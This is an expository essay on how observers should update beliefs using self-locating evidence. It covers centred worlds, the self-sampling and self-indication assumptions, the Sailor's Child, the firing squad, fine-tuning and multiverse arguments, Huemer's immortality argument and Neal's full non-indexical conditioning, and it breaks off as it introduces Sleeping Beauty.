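# Updating beliefs about the world on one's own observations: what "an observer saw this" is evidence for

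## Worlds described from outside and observations made from inside

A hypothesis about the world lists what exists and what happens, and someone with no place in that world could write the list. Evidence comes from an observer inside the world, who sees a red light or remembers this morning's breakfast and reports it with words such as "I", "here" and "now". Bayesian epistemology studies how strongly people ought to believe things and how evidence ought to change those beliefs. Its central rule uses the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, so it needs a way to relate the observer's report to the list. An obvious way is to replace "I observed this" with "there exists an observer who observed this". Philosophers and physicists disagree about whether this replacement loses anything.

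Astronomers face this question when they ask how common life is in the universe. They know of one inhabited planet, and they could not have found themselves on a lifeless one. Several older rules for drawing conclusions from such evidence give conflicting answers, and Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose a new rule in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*.

### Bayes' rule with one observer

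A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a prior is the set of credences someone holds before the evidence comes in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the standard procedure for updating them. A reasoner starts with possibilities that exclude one another and cover every case, and gives them credences that add up to 1. When evidence arrives, the reasoner sets the credence of every possibility that conflicts with it to zero, then scales up the other credences by a common factor until they add up to 1 again. In what follows, the possibilities are world hypotheses. Each one describes a possible world completely but does not indicate which part of it is the reasoner.

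Suppose that a room contains one robot with a light sensor, and a lamp that shines either red or blue. Nobody doubts that the robot exists or that it is the only one. The lamp comes from one of two factories. Lamps from the first shine red on 80% of days, lamps from the second on 20%, and the second factory makes three quarters of all lamps. That gives four possibilities for today:

| | Red today | Blue today |
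|---|---|---|
| Lamp from the first factory | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Lamp from the second factory | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The sensor detects red. The blue column drops to zero, and dividing the red column by its total, 0.35, gives 0.57 for the first factory and 0.43 for the second. Bayes' rule puts the same calculation in one line:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(E | H), the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. For the first factory, the rule gives 0.8 × 0.25 / 0.35, which is 0.57 again.

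The likelihood of 0.8 is for a theory about the lamp that covers two of the four possibilities. Each possibility on its own fixes today's colour, so it makes the evidence either certain or impossible. People can also disagree about the prior, since the procedure does not determine one, and Bayesians have long argued over what else should constrain it. But two people with different priors would still agree on the likelihoods in this example.

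The robot's evidence was "my sensor detects red", but the table used "the robot's sensor detects red", a change that is easy to miss. With only one robot in the room, the two sentences are true in exactly the same worlds.

### Three robots, one red light

The room now contains three robots, A, B and C, with identical programs and sensors. Red light reaches only B's sensor. A complete description of this world gives the position of every robot, the state of every circuit and the reading of every sensor. It does not settle whether "my sensor detects red" is true, because the sentence is true when B's program produces it and false when A's or C's does. If the program has no record of which robot it is running in, even certainty about the exact world does not settle whether the sentence is true. With one robot, each complete world made the evidence certain or impossible. This world does neither,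 so it does not provide the likelihood that Bayes' rule requires.

Replacing the pronoun with a variable, as in "x's sensor detects red", does not remove the need for it. The sentence has no truth value until something fixes x. Adding "for some x" makes it true, but equally true for all three robots, so it carries no information about the sensor that prompted it. Adding "for x = B" also makes it true, but the program can use that version only if it has a record that amounts to "I am B", which contains the pronoun again.

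### Indexicals and centred worlds

Indexicals are words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry, 1979) shows how hard they are to replace. Perry followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket to warn the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that the sack was in his own cart. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but only then did he come to believe "I am making a mess". No name or description can replace "I" in that belief. "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry". The same problem arises with "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi", which might not even fit him, if he had shaved and forgotten. Perry's example of lost campers is closer to the robots,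 since two campers can mark the same guidebook sentences true and still disagree about where they are. His solution separates the state a believer is in from what the person believes. Everyone ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state, though each believes something about a different person.

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) changed the list of possibilities instead. He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. No further fact about the world could give them this knowledge. Lewis therefore used centred worlds, a device he found in W. V. Quine. A centred world is a possible world with a marked position in it, which later writers usually take to be an individual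 and a time. The world in which red light reaches B yields three centred worlds, one per robot. "My sensor detects red" is true at the one that marks B and false at the other two, so the sentence has a definite truth value for every possibility on the list.

On this account, observation is centred from the beginning. Lewis borrows another of Perry's characters, the amnesiac Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in the Stanford library and reads both his own biography and a detailed account of the building. Lingens can learn where he is only if he concludes from the books that exactly one person in the world is in his perceptual situation. "I am in this perceptual situation" is not a fact about the world as a whole, because it is true of only some of its inhabitants. The lone robot case raised no problem because it met the same uniqueness condition.

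Lingens reasons from facts about the world to his own place in it, which Milano (2018), in *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty*, calls the pathfinder mode. Reasoning from one's own situation to what the world is like is the cartographer mode, which includes learning about the world from one's own observations. Milano argues that self-locating information is essential to this mode because it links an observation to the evidence the observation provides.

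According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), Lewis was too optimistic in thinking that Bayesian theory needed no change beyond replacing ordinary worlds with centred ones. The standard updating rule never lowers a credence of 1, but someone who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon has to give up that certainty half an hour later. The entry reports a general consensus that the rule needs to be amended or supplemented, and Milano proposes an extension meant to preserve its essential features.

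Even when no time passes, a prior over worlds does not determine how to divide each world's probability among its centres, or whether a world with more observers should start with a larger share. Two assumptions settle these questions differently. The Self-Sampling Assumption treats the reasoner as a random member of some class of actual observers, while the Self-Indication Assumption favours worlds with more observers.

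Some philosophers deny that beliefs have centred contents. In *First-Person Propositions*, Caie and Ninan (2025) argue that such contents make communication too hard. If the objects of belief are properties people ascribe to themselves, as Lewis held, a listener who is unsure who he is often cannot know that any of his beliefs agrees with the speaker's. Caie and Ninan conclude that the objects of belief are ordinary propositions, true or false for everyone alike. But they keep self-ascription as a separate psychological relation, with properties as its objects, so their view still includes what the robot's program lacks. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they deny that self-locating beliefs are needed to explain action. On their account, if my trousers are on fire, I roll on the ground and my friend does not, because only I can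 make my body roll. Perry was still defending essential indexicals in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022). This part of the dispute seems to matter less for evidence than for action. Even if differences in ability explained everything the robots do, the complete description would still leave open whether "my sensor detects red" is true.

### Three readings of "I see red"

The evidence can therefore be read in at least three ways: that someone observed this, that this particular individual observed this, or that I, whichever individual I am, observed this. To judge a reading, we have to ask how probable the evidence is in a given world and what in that world makes it true.

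The choice affects the numbers in the robot example. Suppose two theories each have a prior of 1/2, and both put exactly three robots in the room, so the robots' existence is not in question. On the one-red theory, red light reaches only one sensor, with equal chances for A, B and C. On the all-red theory, it reaches all three. One robot's sensor detects red, and its program has to update the probabilities of the two theories.

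| Evidence | Likelihood, one-red | Likelihood, all-red | New credence in one-red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some robot detects red | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Robot B detects red | 1/3 | 1 | 1/4 |
| I, whichever robot I am, detect red | 1/3, if the three centres count equally | 1 | 1/4 |

"Some robot detects red" is existential evidence, which is convenient because a world hypothesis needs no additions to give it a probability. In this case, however, updating on it leaves the program's probabilities unchanged. An engineer outside the room who heard only that at least one sensor had detected red would have the same evidence as the robot. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, keeps the existential form but includes everything the observer remembers. The rule of Brewer, Lewis and Goodman adds that the person with those memories was the one selected.

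Naming a particular robot gives a different answer, but the program has to know which name to use. In the table the choice does not matter, because A, B and C are interchangeable and each name gives 1/4. Suppose instead that under the one-red theory the light always reaches B. If the program has learned "B detects red", its credence in one-red stays at 1/2, but if it has learned "A detects red", its credence falls to zero. A program with no record of which robot is its own cannot tell which of these it has learned. Counting the three centres equally still gives 1/4.

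Lewis made the same objection to philosophers who hold that two worlds can be alike in every quality and differ only in which individual plays which part. Such a philosopher might say that the god on the tallest mountain merely doesn't know whether he lives in the actual world or in a copy where the two gods have traded places. Lewis replies that even if the god knows he is in the actual world, it still has two mountains, and for all he knows he lives on either. He knows every true proposition, including the one expressed by his sentence "I am on the tallest mountain", but he does not know that his sentence expresses that proposition.

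The reading with "I" describes what the robot has learned without requiring a name. But it needs a rule for weighing centres, which is not part of any world hypothesis, and the 1/3 in the last row of the table depends on that rule.

The readings also differ in what makes the evidence true. "Someone observed this" needs only an observer somewhere with the right observation. "This particular individual observed this" also needs some fact that makes an individual in one world hypothesis the same individual as in another. The truth of "I observed this" depends on the centre as well as the world. Under every reading, something physical has to count as the observation, which requires a bridge rule specifying which physical states correspond to which observations. The engineer who wired a robot's sensor can supply the rule for that robot, but a brain has no wiring diagram that marks which of its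 states are experiences of red.

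## "Someone exists" and "I exist" as evidence

In the robot example, everyone knew how many robots were in the room, and only the colour of the light was uncertain. Whether an observer exists can also be uncertain. If life rarely arises, most planets stay barren, and an astronomer who finds herself alive seems to have learned something about how rare life is. What she has learned depends on whether her evidence is that someone exists or that she exists.

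### Two planets

Katja Grace, in *Your existence is informative*, argues against an associate who held that "this planet has life" supports a theory exactly as much as "there exists a planet with life". In her example, each possible world has two planets, and life arises on both, only the first, only the second, or neither. These four worlds start out equally likely.

| World | Prior | After "some planet has life" | Weighted by inhabited planets |
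|---|---|---|---|
| Both planets have life | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Only the left planet | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Only the right planet | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Existential evidence eliminates the lifeless world and scales up the other three equally. In the last column, a world gets one share of probability for each inhabited planet, as it does under the Self-Indication Assumption. One of Grace's readers worked out these figures, and Grace replied that she was not arguing for that assumption in particular. She claims only that the two pieces of evidence differ. A world in which only the other planet has life is compatible with "some planet has life" but not with "this planet has life".

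Grace herself raises the difficulty that the planets in the model have no distinguishing marks, so nothing determines which planet in one world is the same as "this planet" in another. A modeller has to choose, and one choice seems to remove the difference between "this planet has life" and "some planet has life". If "this planet" refers to an inhabited planet in every world that contains life, both statements are false only in the lifeless world. But then the observer no longer knows that she is on "this planet", because in the world with two inhabited planets she might be on the other one.

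Grace also tries a mixed definition, on which "this planet" means the planet the observer actually occupies and, in each of the other possible worlds, some inhabited planet. That doesn't help, since the observer's planet could still have been barren while the other had life. Either someone else might exist when I do not, or "I" refers to something that always exists and I can't tell whether I am that thing.

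We can test the argument by letting the observer read a sign with her planet's name on it. If she uses only existential evidence, she starts with a credence of 1/3 that both planets have life. If she reads "Left", her evidence becomes "someone is on Left", which is true in two of the worlds, and her credence rises to 1/2. It also rises to 1/2 if she reads "Right". She could have predicted the rise before looking, so she had no good reason to start at 1/3. *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell, 2022) describes a similar case, in which there are equal chances of one or two people existing, and each person flips a coin. Before the flip, someone who updates on existential evidence has a credence of 1/2 that she is alone. Afterwards her credence is 2/5, whichever way the coin lands.

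The observer could instead keep 1/3 and divide each world's probability equally among its inhabitants. Reading "Left" would then leave her credence that both planets have life at 1/3. But life on Right had a chance of 1/2, independent of what happened on Left, and it is hard to see why her presence on Left should lower it. With the weighted figures, her credence that both planets have life is 1/2 before she reads "Left" and stays at 1/2 afterward. The weighted answer therefore looks better in this case, although Grace's argument about redefinition does not establish this by itself, because it shows that "I" adds information to "someone" but not how much. Grace also accepts that the Self-Sampling Assumption probably gives no update from merely learning that one exists.

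### The Sailor's Child

Neal gives a more everyday example in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. A sailor visits two ports, and a woman in each wants to have a child with him. He tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he will have a child with each woman. If it lands heads, he will have one child, with the woman whose city comes first in *The Sailor's Guide to Ports*, a book he owns but has not read. You are this sailor's child. You know how he made the decision, but you have never seen the guide and do not know whether he had another child. How likely is it that you are his only child?

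If the coin landed heads, your mother's city had a 1/2 chance of coming first, so your birth had a probability of 1/2. If it landed tails, your birth was certain. Bayes' rule gives

P(heads | I was born) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3

The existential evidence "the sailor has at least one child" would have left the probability at 1/2, since he has at least one child either way. (Neal also reaches 1/3 from existential evidence, but only by including everything the child remembers.)

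Neal suggests that anyone who doubts the answer consider the mother's view. She existed before the coin toss, so the birth is ordinary evidence for her. It had a probability of 1/2 if the coin landed heads and 1 if it landed tails. She therefore gives heads a probability of 1/3, without any theory about locating herself in the world. She and her child know the same facts about the sailor, so it would be odd for them to disagree.

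The guide provides another check. If you find that it lists your city first, you would have been born however the coin landed, so the probability of heads goes back to 1/2. A child might instead start at 1/2, because the sailor was bound to have some child, and think that after tails he is equally likely to be either of the two children. If he then finds his city listed first, he has to raise the probability of heads to 2/3. This seems strange, because the coin was fair and made no difference to whether he was born.

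Mother and child still differ, because she could have found out that she was not going to have a child, whereas the child could not have found out that he had not been born. Some philosophers think his existence is therefore not evidence of anything.

### The firing squad

Their objection has four steps:

1. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under that hypothesis.
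2. These probabilities must allow for how the observation came about.
3. Nobody can observe his own absence. So, given that I observe anything at all, the probability that I find myself existing is 1.
4. This is true under every hypothesis, so my existence favours none of them.

The second step is sound in other settings. The physicist Arthur Eddington described a net that cannot hold small fish. If every fish in the catch is long, that is no evidence that the lake contains only long fish, because the catch would look the same if the lake were also full of small ones. The philosopher Elliott Sober used similar reasoning against the argument for a cosmic designer from fine-tuning, the apparent fact that the constants of physics fall within the narrow range that permits life. Sober replied that we could not have observed constants outside that range.

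John Leslie's firing squad is a well-known counterexample. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss, so he concludes that they meant to. Suppose that a marksman who is trying to hit him misses one time in ten. Fifty independent misses then have a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, whereas a plot to spare him would make them almost certain. Even if he had put the odds of a plot at one in a million, they are now about 10⁴⁴ to one in favour. But the prisoner could not have observed his own death. If the third step is correct, his survival has a probability of 1 with or without a plot, and the odds stay at one in a million. A spectator could have seen him die, so the spectator may still infer a plot from the same misses, even though the prisoner may not.

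Sober accepted that a selection effect is at work in everyday cases like this one. Weisberg, in *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005), replies that Sober's view rules out plainly correct inferences and confuses what a reasoner should treat as background when working out likelihoods. The third step puts "I am observing something" into the background. For the prisoner, this already includes his survival, which the shots put in doubt. He can treat the rifles and the marksmen's usual accuracy as background, but not his survival. The net is different because its mesh is the same whatever the lake contains. Weisberg concludes that the observation of fine-tuning is informative too.

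This reply seems right, but the prisoner's evidence is more than the fact that he exists. McCutcheon (2020), in *Existence Is Not Evidence for Immortality*, imagines that the prisoner faints just before the shots and wakes up an hour later with amnesia. He can truthfully say "I exist now", but he has no evidence of a conspiracy. For that he needs something like "fifty marksmen fired at me and I am still alive". This does not save the third step, however, because his existence becomes strong evidence once he knows what could have ended it. If somebody tells him about the firing squad, he can infer the conspiracy from the fact that he is alive.

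### One universe or many

Fine-tuning is also the basis of an argument for a multiverse, a reality that contains many universes with different constants. If a single universe has only a slim chance of permitting life, life is much more likely to exist somewhere if there are many universes. In 1987 the philosopher Ian Hacking compared one form of this argument to a mistake he called the inverse gambler's fallacy. An onlooker asks a gambler whether the dice have already been rolled many times. The gambler waits for the next roll, sees a double six and concludes that they have. But the probability of a double six on this roll is 1/36, however many rolls came before it.

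Roger White developed the charge in 2000. He named our universe α and argued that "α has life" does not favour a multiverse, because α's chance of having life-permitting constants does not depend on whether other universes exist. Everyone in the debate agrees that "some universe has life" does favour one.

White justifies using the specific statement by appealing to the requirement of total evidence, under which a reasoner should update on the most informative relevant statement available. Suppose I feel sick and someone suggests that Adam got drunk last night. If I knew only that somebody felt sick, this might be some evidence that he did. But I know that the sick person is me, so I can't reason from the weaker statement.

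Leslie replied that the dice story leaves out how the gambler comes to see the roll. In Hacking's version, he sees it whatever the result. In another version, he waits outside and someone calls him in only after a double six. The chance of a call is then 1/36 if there is one roll and about 94% if there are a hundred, so being called in favours a hundred rolls over one by a factor of about 34. Our situation seems closer to this version, since nobody is present to observe a lifeless universe. But the gambler exists before the call, and White doubts that I was one of a pool of possible beings, with more chances of being selected if there are more universes.

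Isaacs and colleagues accept the requirement of total evidence but deny that White has shown what the specific evidence supports. They begin with the name α. Suppose there are either one or two universes, labelled "Universe One" and "Universe Two" on the outside, where no inhabitant can see the labels. Roger lives in Universe One and calls his universe α. He knows the chance that Universe One has life, but he can't simply use that chance as his prior probability for "α has life", because for all he knows α is Universe Two.

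They also show that a name can hide a selection effect. Let "β" refer to Universe One if that universe has life or is the only one, and otherwise to Universe Two. As it happens, β is Universe One, so it has the same chance of life as Universe One. But the prior probability of "β has life" is higher than that of "Universe One has life", because β was defined to refer to a universe with life if there is one.

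White later regretted using a proper name and put the question in the first person: do more universes make it more likely that I would observe this? Isaacs and colleagues answer with a model in which there is either one universe or four. Each universe is a room in one of four equally likely colours, and each holds at most one person. I find myself in a black room, and the table shows how much this observation raises the odds of four universes over one.

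| Updating rule | Every room has a person | Each room has a 10% chance of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Existential evidence, "someone is in a black room" | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Self-Indication | 4 | 4 |
| Self-Sampling | 1 | 3.4 |

When people are rare, the chance that someone is in a black room is 0.025 with one universe and about 0.096 with four, which gives the factor of 3.9. Self-Sampling uses the proportion of people who are in black rooms, which is the same with one universe or four. But the chance that anyone exists rises from 0.1 to 0.34, so the odds still change. None of this requires a pool of possible beings, only that I would be less likely to observe anything if there were no observers.

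White objected that if more universes gave me more opportunities to exist, the argument would work just as well without fine-tuning, and the middle row confirms this. Stricter fine-tuning reduces the expected number of observers by the same factor whether there is one universe or many, so White was mistaken in thinking that it would weaken such an argument.

The rules agree for a mathematical reason. Let p be the probability that a universe has life. The probability that exactly one universe has life is p if there is one universe and 2p(1 − p) if there are two, which is larger whenever p is below 1/2. Suppose also that, once the number of inhabited universes is fixed, my evidence has no bearing on how many empty ones there are. Then any updating rule has to favour two universes over one. Isaacs and colleagues prove a general version for any number of universes smaller than 1/p. They assume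 that universes are independent and have the same chances, and that a person's evidence depends only on what happens in his own universe. They acknowledge that these assumptions are idealised, but Hacking and White also relied on independence.

*Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence* notes that "this universe has life" also implies that this universe exists. More universes might well make that more likely, as Rodney Holder had objected to White in 2002. The paper offers White a reply, which is to treat the existence of this universe as background and ask what its fine-tuning adds. To find the probability of a sentence containing "this", one works out its probability for each thing "this" might refer to and takes a weighted average. Each candidate universe, given that it exists, has the same chance of permitting life whether or not there are others, so the average is also the same and fine-tuning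 adds no evidence for more universes.

This defends White's objection by narrowing the question. It may well show that fine-tuning does not itself support the multiverse. But someone who wants to know how many universes there are cannot treat the existence of this one as mere background knowledge, for the same reason that the prisoner cannot treat his survival that way. White used the requirement of total evidence against the multiverse argument, but the same requirement counts against considering only fine-tuning.

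The latest form of the dispute concerns histories rather than universes. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (Baxter 2026) compares theories on which only one course of physical events is actual with theories on which many are. The main example of the latter is Everettian or "many-worlds" quantum mechanics, in which different outcomes of a quantum process all occur, on different branches of the world. If life is extremely rare among possible histories, a single actual history would probably have been lifeless, but with many actual histories, life can be almost certain to exist somewhere. If life is common among possible histories, the argument gives little support to many-history theories.

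Baxter states the evidence as "a life-bearing evidential situation is actual", which is existential evidence. He considers the reply that nobody could have observed a lifeless history, and answers that this explains why we don't observe one but not why there is any life to observe anything. His answer resembles Weisberg's, but his evidence is weaker than the prisoner's. Baxter knows that this history contains life, which is more specific than knowing that some history does, so White's demand for total evidence applies directly to him.

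The theorem about universes does not settle this case, because branches are not independent universes with equal chances. Quantum mechanics gives them weights, which produce its ordinary predictions. If the branches with life have a tiny total weight, an observer should apparently not expect to be on one. Baxter agrees that the weights determine what a typical observer should expect to see, but denies that they explain why there are any observers. This position is hard to reconcile with the rest of physics. If every outcome occurs on some branch, then "someone observed this" is certain however improbable the experimental result, and existential evidence would make every such result easy to explain. Baxter accepts that a low-weight branch with some observation on it should not automatically count as strong support. He therefore needs a reason to treat life differently, and he offers only the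 distinction between what a typical observer should expect to see and why there are any observers.

Baxter also considers why we see no sign of life elsewhere. If the expected number of independent origins of life in a history is 0.01, only about 1% of histories contain life, but 99.5% of those contain exactly one origin. If life is that rare, we should expect to seem alone whether there is one actual history or many, so our apparent solitude does not help to choose between them.

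### Whether "I" names a fixed individual

The name α was a problem because nobody inside a universe could tell which universe it referred to. The same problem arises with people. In *Existence Is Evidence of Immortality*, Michael Huemer takes "I" to refer to one particular individual and uses this to argue for reincarnation.

Huemer distinguishes Restrictive theories of persons, on which a person can live only once, from Permissive theories, on which the conditions for being a given person can recur, so that someone who dies may live again. He thinks it at least plausible that the past is infinite. He assumes that, before looking at the evidence, a person is no more likely to be born in this century than in any earlier one.

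Suppose that a Restrictive theory gives my birth in this century a probability of 1%. It must then give my birth in each earlier century a probability of at least 1%. Since the theory allows me to be born only once, these probabilities add up, and over 200 centuries they come to at least 200%, which is impossible. Any smaller probability above zero also adds up to more than 100% over enough centuries. If the past is infinite, a Restrictive theory must therefore give my being alive now a probability of zero, while a Permissive theory can give it more than zero. Since I am alive, Huemer concludes that either the past is finite or people can live more than once, and that if they can, they will, given enough time.

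He compares this to being kidnapped by one of two demons. One flips a coin ten times and releases the victim only if every flip lands heads, which has a probability of 1/1024. The other requires an infinite run of heads, which has a probability of zero. A victim who is released can be certain that the ten-flip demon took him.

The argument works only if the evidence is that this particular individual is alive. Huemer accepts that the choice between the theories makes no difference to whether someone just like me exists now, only to whether that person would be me. He defends using "I" by appealing to the requirement of total evidence, because "I am alive now" is more informative than "someone like this is alive at some time".

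Täljedal (2020), in *A Note on Huemer's Claim to Immortality*, objects that Huemer confuses an infinitesimal probability with its limit, zero. McCutcheon instead objects to the evidence, using David Chalmers's distinction between two ways of interpreting a sentence. The secondary intension keeps the reference fixed, so if "this person" refers to Huemer, we ask in which worlds Huemer exists. The primary intension lets the reference vary with the speaker, so we ask in which centred worlds the sentence would be true if the person at the centre said it. On its primary intension, "This person exists in this century" is true at every centre, so it has a probability of 1 under both theories and supports neither.

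McCutcheon uses a coin experiment to show why a reasoner should not update on the secondary intension. Either a thousand people each toss a coin ten times, or only participants 1 to 10 do. You then receive one of the tossed coins at random and learn that it landed heads every time. This isn't evidence about the number of participants, since the probability is 1/1024 either way. Suppose the coin is in fact number 700, though you can't know this. The secondary intension of "this coin landed heads ten times" is then that coin 700 landed heads ten times. That has a probability of zero if only ten people took part, because nobody would have tossed coin 700, so updating on it would make you certain that a thousand people took part. But you can't use a fact about coin 700 without knowing that you are holding coin 700, just as the robot's program could not use "B detects red" without a record of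 which robot it was running in.

Huemer's argument has another odd consequence in an infinite world where a Restrictive theory is true. Everyone there lives exactly once, yet everyone who shares his confidence in an infinite past can use his argument to become certain of something false. The firing squad inference is much safer because, without a plot, almost every prisoner dies and only a very rare survivor draws the wrong conclusion.

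Huemer argues against the claim that one's own existence can never be evidence by saying that your existence is obviously evidence that your parents were not infertile. McCutcheon answers that "my parents were infertile" is an indexical hypothesis. Perhaps 95% of adults are fertile, but close to 100% of people's parents are, and "my parents" refers to members of the second group. A theory of persons is true or false for everyone, so your existence does not select for it in the way it selects for fertile parents. McCutcheon concludes that the mere fact that you exist cannot count against a theory that can be stated without indexicals, provided the theory predicts observers.

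McCutcheon's last example shows a drawback of that rule. In it, you are the only conscious being in the universe, immortal but mostly asleep. A process produces an endless string of letters. Each time it produces a C, you wake up, see the next letter and then forget everything. On theory A, one letter in a thousand is a C, and an E follows a third of the time. On theory B, only one letter in a million is a C, but an E follows two thirds of the time. You are awake and see an E. McCutcheon gives theory B a probability of 2/3, because E makes up a larger share of what you see if B is true. Theory A would produce 500 times as many moments like this one, but on his view that is irrelevant. Anyone who weights worlds by the number of matching observers would strongly favour theory A.

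The choice between these ways of counting also affects the evidence for reincarnation. Jäger, in *Immortal Beauty*, agrees that Huemer's argument fails. But he argues that the view that gives the answer 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle with the same structure as the Sailor's Child, gives people in some situations surprisingly strong evidence that they will be reincarnated. So giving up the fixed individual is not enough to make one's existence uninformative.

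"I" then has to get its reference in some other way, and McCutcheon suggests a very specific description of one's situation. His own includes two computer screens, a broken pencil, a deck of cards, a black 2005 Sequoia outside the window and two dogs on the couch. The description is meant to pick out every situation he might be in for all he knows, including those of any exact copies of him.

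## Conditioning on everything one remembers

McCutcheon's description of his room, with the broken pencil and the two dogs, would fit very few people in any world. If it included everything he remembers, it would probably fit only him. Radford Neal's rule, Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC), uses descriptions this long. It keeps the existential form, "someone in the world observed this", but replaces "this" with the observer's entire memory, described without the words "I" or "now".

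The rule applies the requirement of total evidence in full. In practice nobody conditions on everything, because most of the evidence makes no difference. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* gives the example of a weather forecast, which needs the barometer reading but not the name of the forecaster's kindergarten teacher. Including the name would do no harm, because irrelevant information doesn't change the probabilities. Neal therefore recommends including everything when it is unclear what is relevant, as he thinks it usually is in puzzles about observers.

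### Three coin flips

Suppose you are a subject in an experiment. Going by the usual research budgets, you consider every number of subjects from 1 to 20 equally likely. Each subject goes to a separate room, flips a fair coin three times and writes down the result. You write HTT. What should you now believe about the number of subjects?

If your evidence is "some subject recorded HTT", the likelihood for n subjects is 1 − (7/8)ⁿ, because each subject has a 7/8 chance of recording something else. Scaling these likelihoods to add up to 1 gives probabilities that rise from 0.0093 for one subject to 0.0690 for twenty.

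Neal thinks this is wrong for two reasons. First, you were going to record some sequence or other, so recording HTT in particular should not change your beliefs about the number of subjects. Second, the experimenters were more likely to recruit you if they needed many people, so your recruitment should favour large numbers more strongly than the calculation does. Conditioning on first-person evidence accounts for both points. If the experimenters choose n subjects from a pool of M people, they choose you with probability n/M, and you then flip HTT with probability 1/8 whatever n is. Everything except n cancels, so the probability of n subjects is n divided by 1 + 2 + … + 20, or n/210.

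Existential evidence gives the same answer once the description is long enough. You know that the person who recorded HTT has your age and hair colour, went to a school like yours, and shares your taste in music. Let ε be the tiny probability that a given subject has all these traits. The probability that the subject has them and flips HTT is ε/8, and the probability that at least one of n subjects does is very nearly nε/8. The factor ε/8 is the same for every n, so it cancels, leaving n/210.

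| Number of subjects | Before the flips | "Someone recorded HTT" | "Someone with all my traits recorded HTT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0.0093 | 0.0048 |
| 5 | 0.0500 | 0.0361 | 0.0238 |
| 10 | 0.0500 | 0.0547 | 0.0476 |
| 20 | 0.0500 | 0.0690 | 0.0952 |

### From "at least one" to a count

The approximation does most of the work in FNC. From here on, let ε be the probability that a single candidate fits the whole description, including the coin flips. All n candidates fail to fit it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so at least one fits it with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Expanding the power gives

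1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ = nε − n(n − 1)ε²/2 + …

The first term, nε, is the expected number of candidates who fit. The next term corrects for cases in which two of them fit, which the first term counts twice. It is (n − 1)ε/2 times the first, so when nε is far below 1, we can ignore it and the later terms. With 20 subjects and an ε of one in a billion, this changes the result by about one part in a hundred million.

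With HTT alone, ε is 1/8, so nε for 20 subjects is 2.5, which cannot be a probability. The probability that someone records HTT is about 0.80 with twelve subjects, and eight more raise it only to 0.93. With the long description, the twentieth subject adds as much to the probability as the first.

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* uses the same approximation but then multiplies by the probability that the person who fits is the one selected. In the coin experiment, the result depends on the class from which that person is selected. If the class is the n subjects, the extra factor is 1/n, which cancels the n and leaves every number from 1 to 20 equally likely. If the class is the whole recruitment pool, the factor is 1/M for every n, and the probability of n is again n/210. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman argue that the choice of class does not affect substantive conclusions as long as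 the class is large enough for the question, and here the pool seems to be the right choice. They include the extra factor because nε also grows with the population of the universe, which they think favors crowded universes unreasonably.

### Why the rule needs no reference class

FNC usually agrees with the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) and the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) combined. Suppose two theories are equally likely on ordinary evidence. Theory A predicts 8 billion humans and 92 billion aliens, and theory B predicts 4 billion humans and 6 billion aliens. Only a human could have your memories, and each human has the same tiny chance ε of having them.

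If your reference class is all observers, your chance of being human under SSA is 8/100 on theory A and 4/10 on theory B, which favours B by five to one. If your reference class is humans, SSA favours neither theory. SIA then multiplies the odds by the ratio of the class's sizes under the two theories.

| Reference class | Odds of A to B, SSA alone | Factor from SIA | Odds of A to B, both |
|---|---|---|---|
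| All observers | 1 to 5 | 10 | 2 to 1 |
| Humans | 1 to 1 | 2 | 2 to 1 |

SSA divides by the size of the reference class and SIA multiplies by it, so the size cancels. This leaves the expected number of observers with your memories, which is 8 billion × ε under A and 4 billion × ε under B. FNC uses the probability that at least one such observer exists, which is almost the same number when matches are rare. FNC therefore gives the same odds of two to one in favor of A, without requiring a decision about which observers you might have been.

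The agreement holds only if the reference class includes everyone who could have had your observations and the expected number of matches is small under both theories. In a universe so large that someone is bound to have your exact memories, adding observers doesn't raise the probability of a match, so FNC no longer agrees with the other two assumptions.

One can use the rule without knowing the value of ε. Neal suggests separating scientific memories, which many people share, from the personal memories that make someone unique. Conditioning on the scientific memories gives what we ordinarily call a prior over theories. The personal memories then matter only through the number of chances each theory gives them to occur. The probabilities involved don't have to come from a random physical process. They can also reflect ignorance of the facts or an inability to work out what a theory implies.

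### Sleeping Beauty

The best-known test of these rules is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga described in 2000. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, put her back to sleep with a drug that erases her memory of that awakening, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the whole procedure in advance, but when she wakes up she can't tell what day it is. What probability should she then give to the coin having landed heads?

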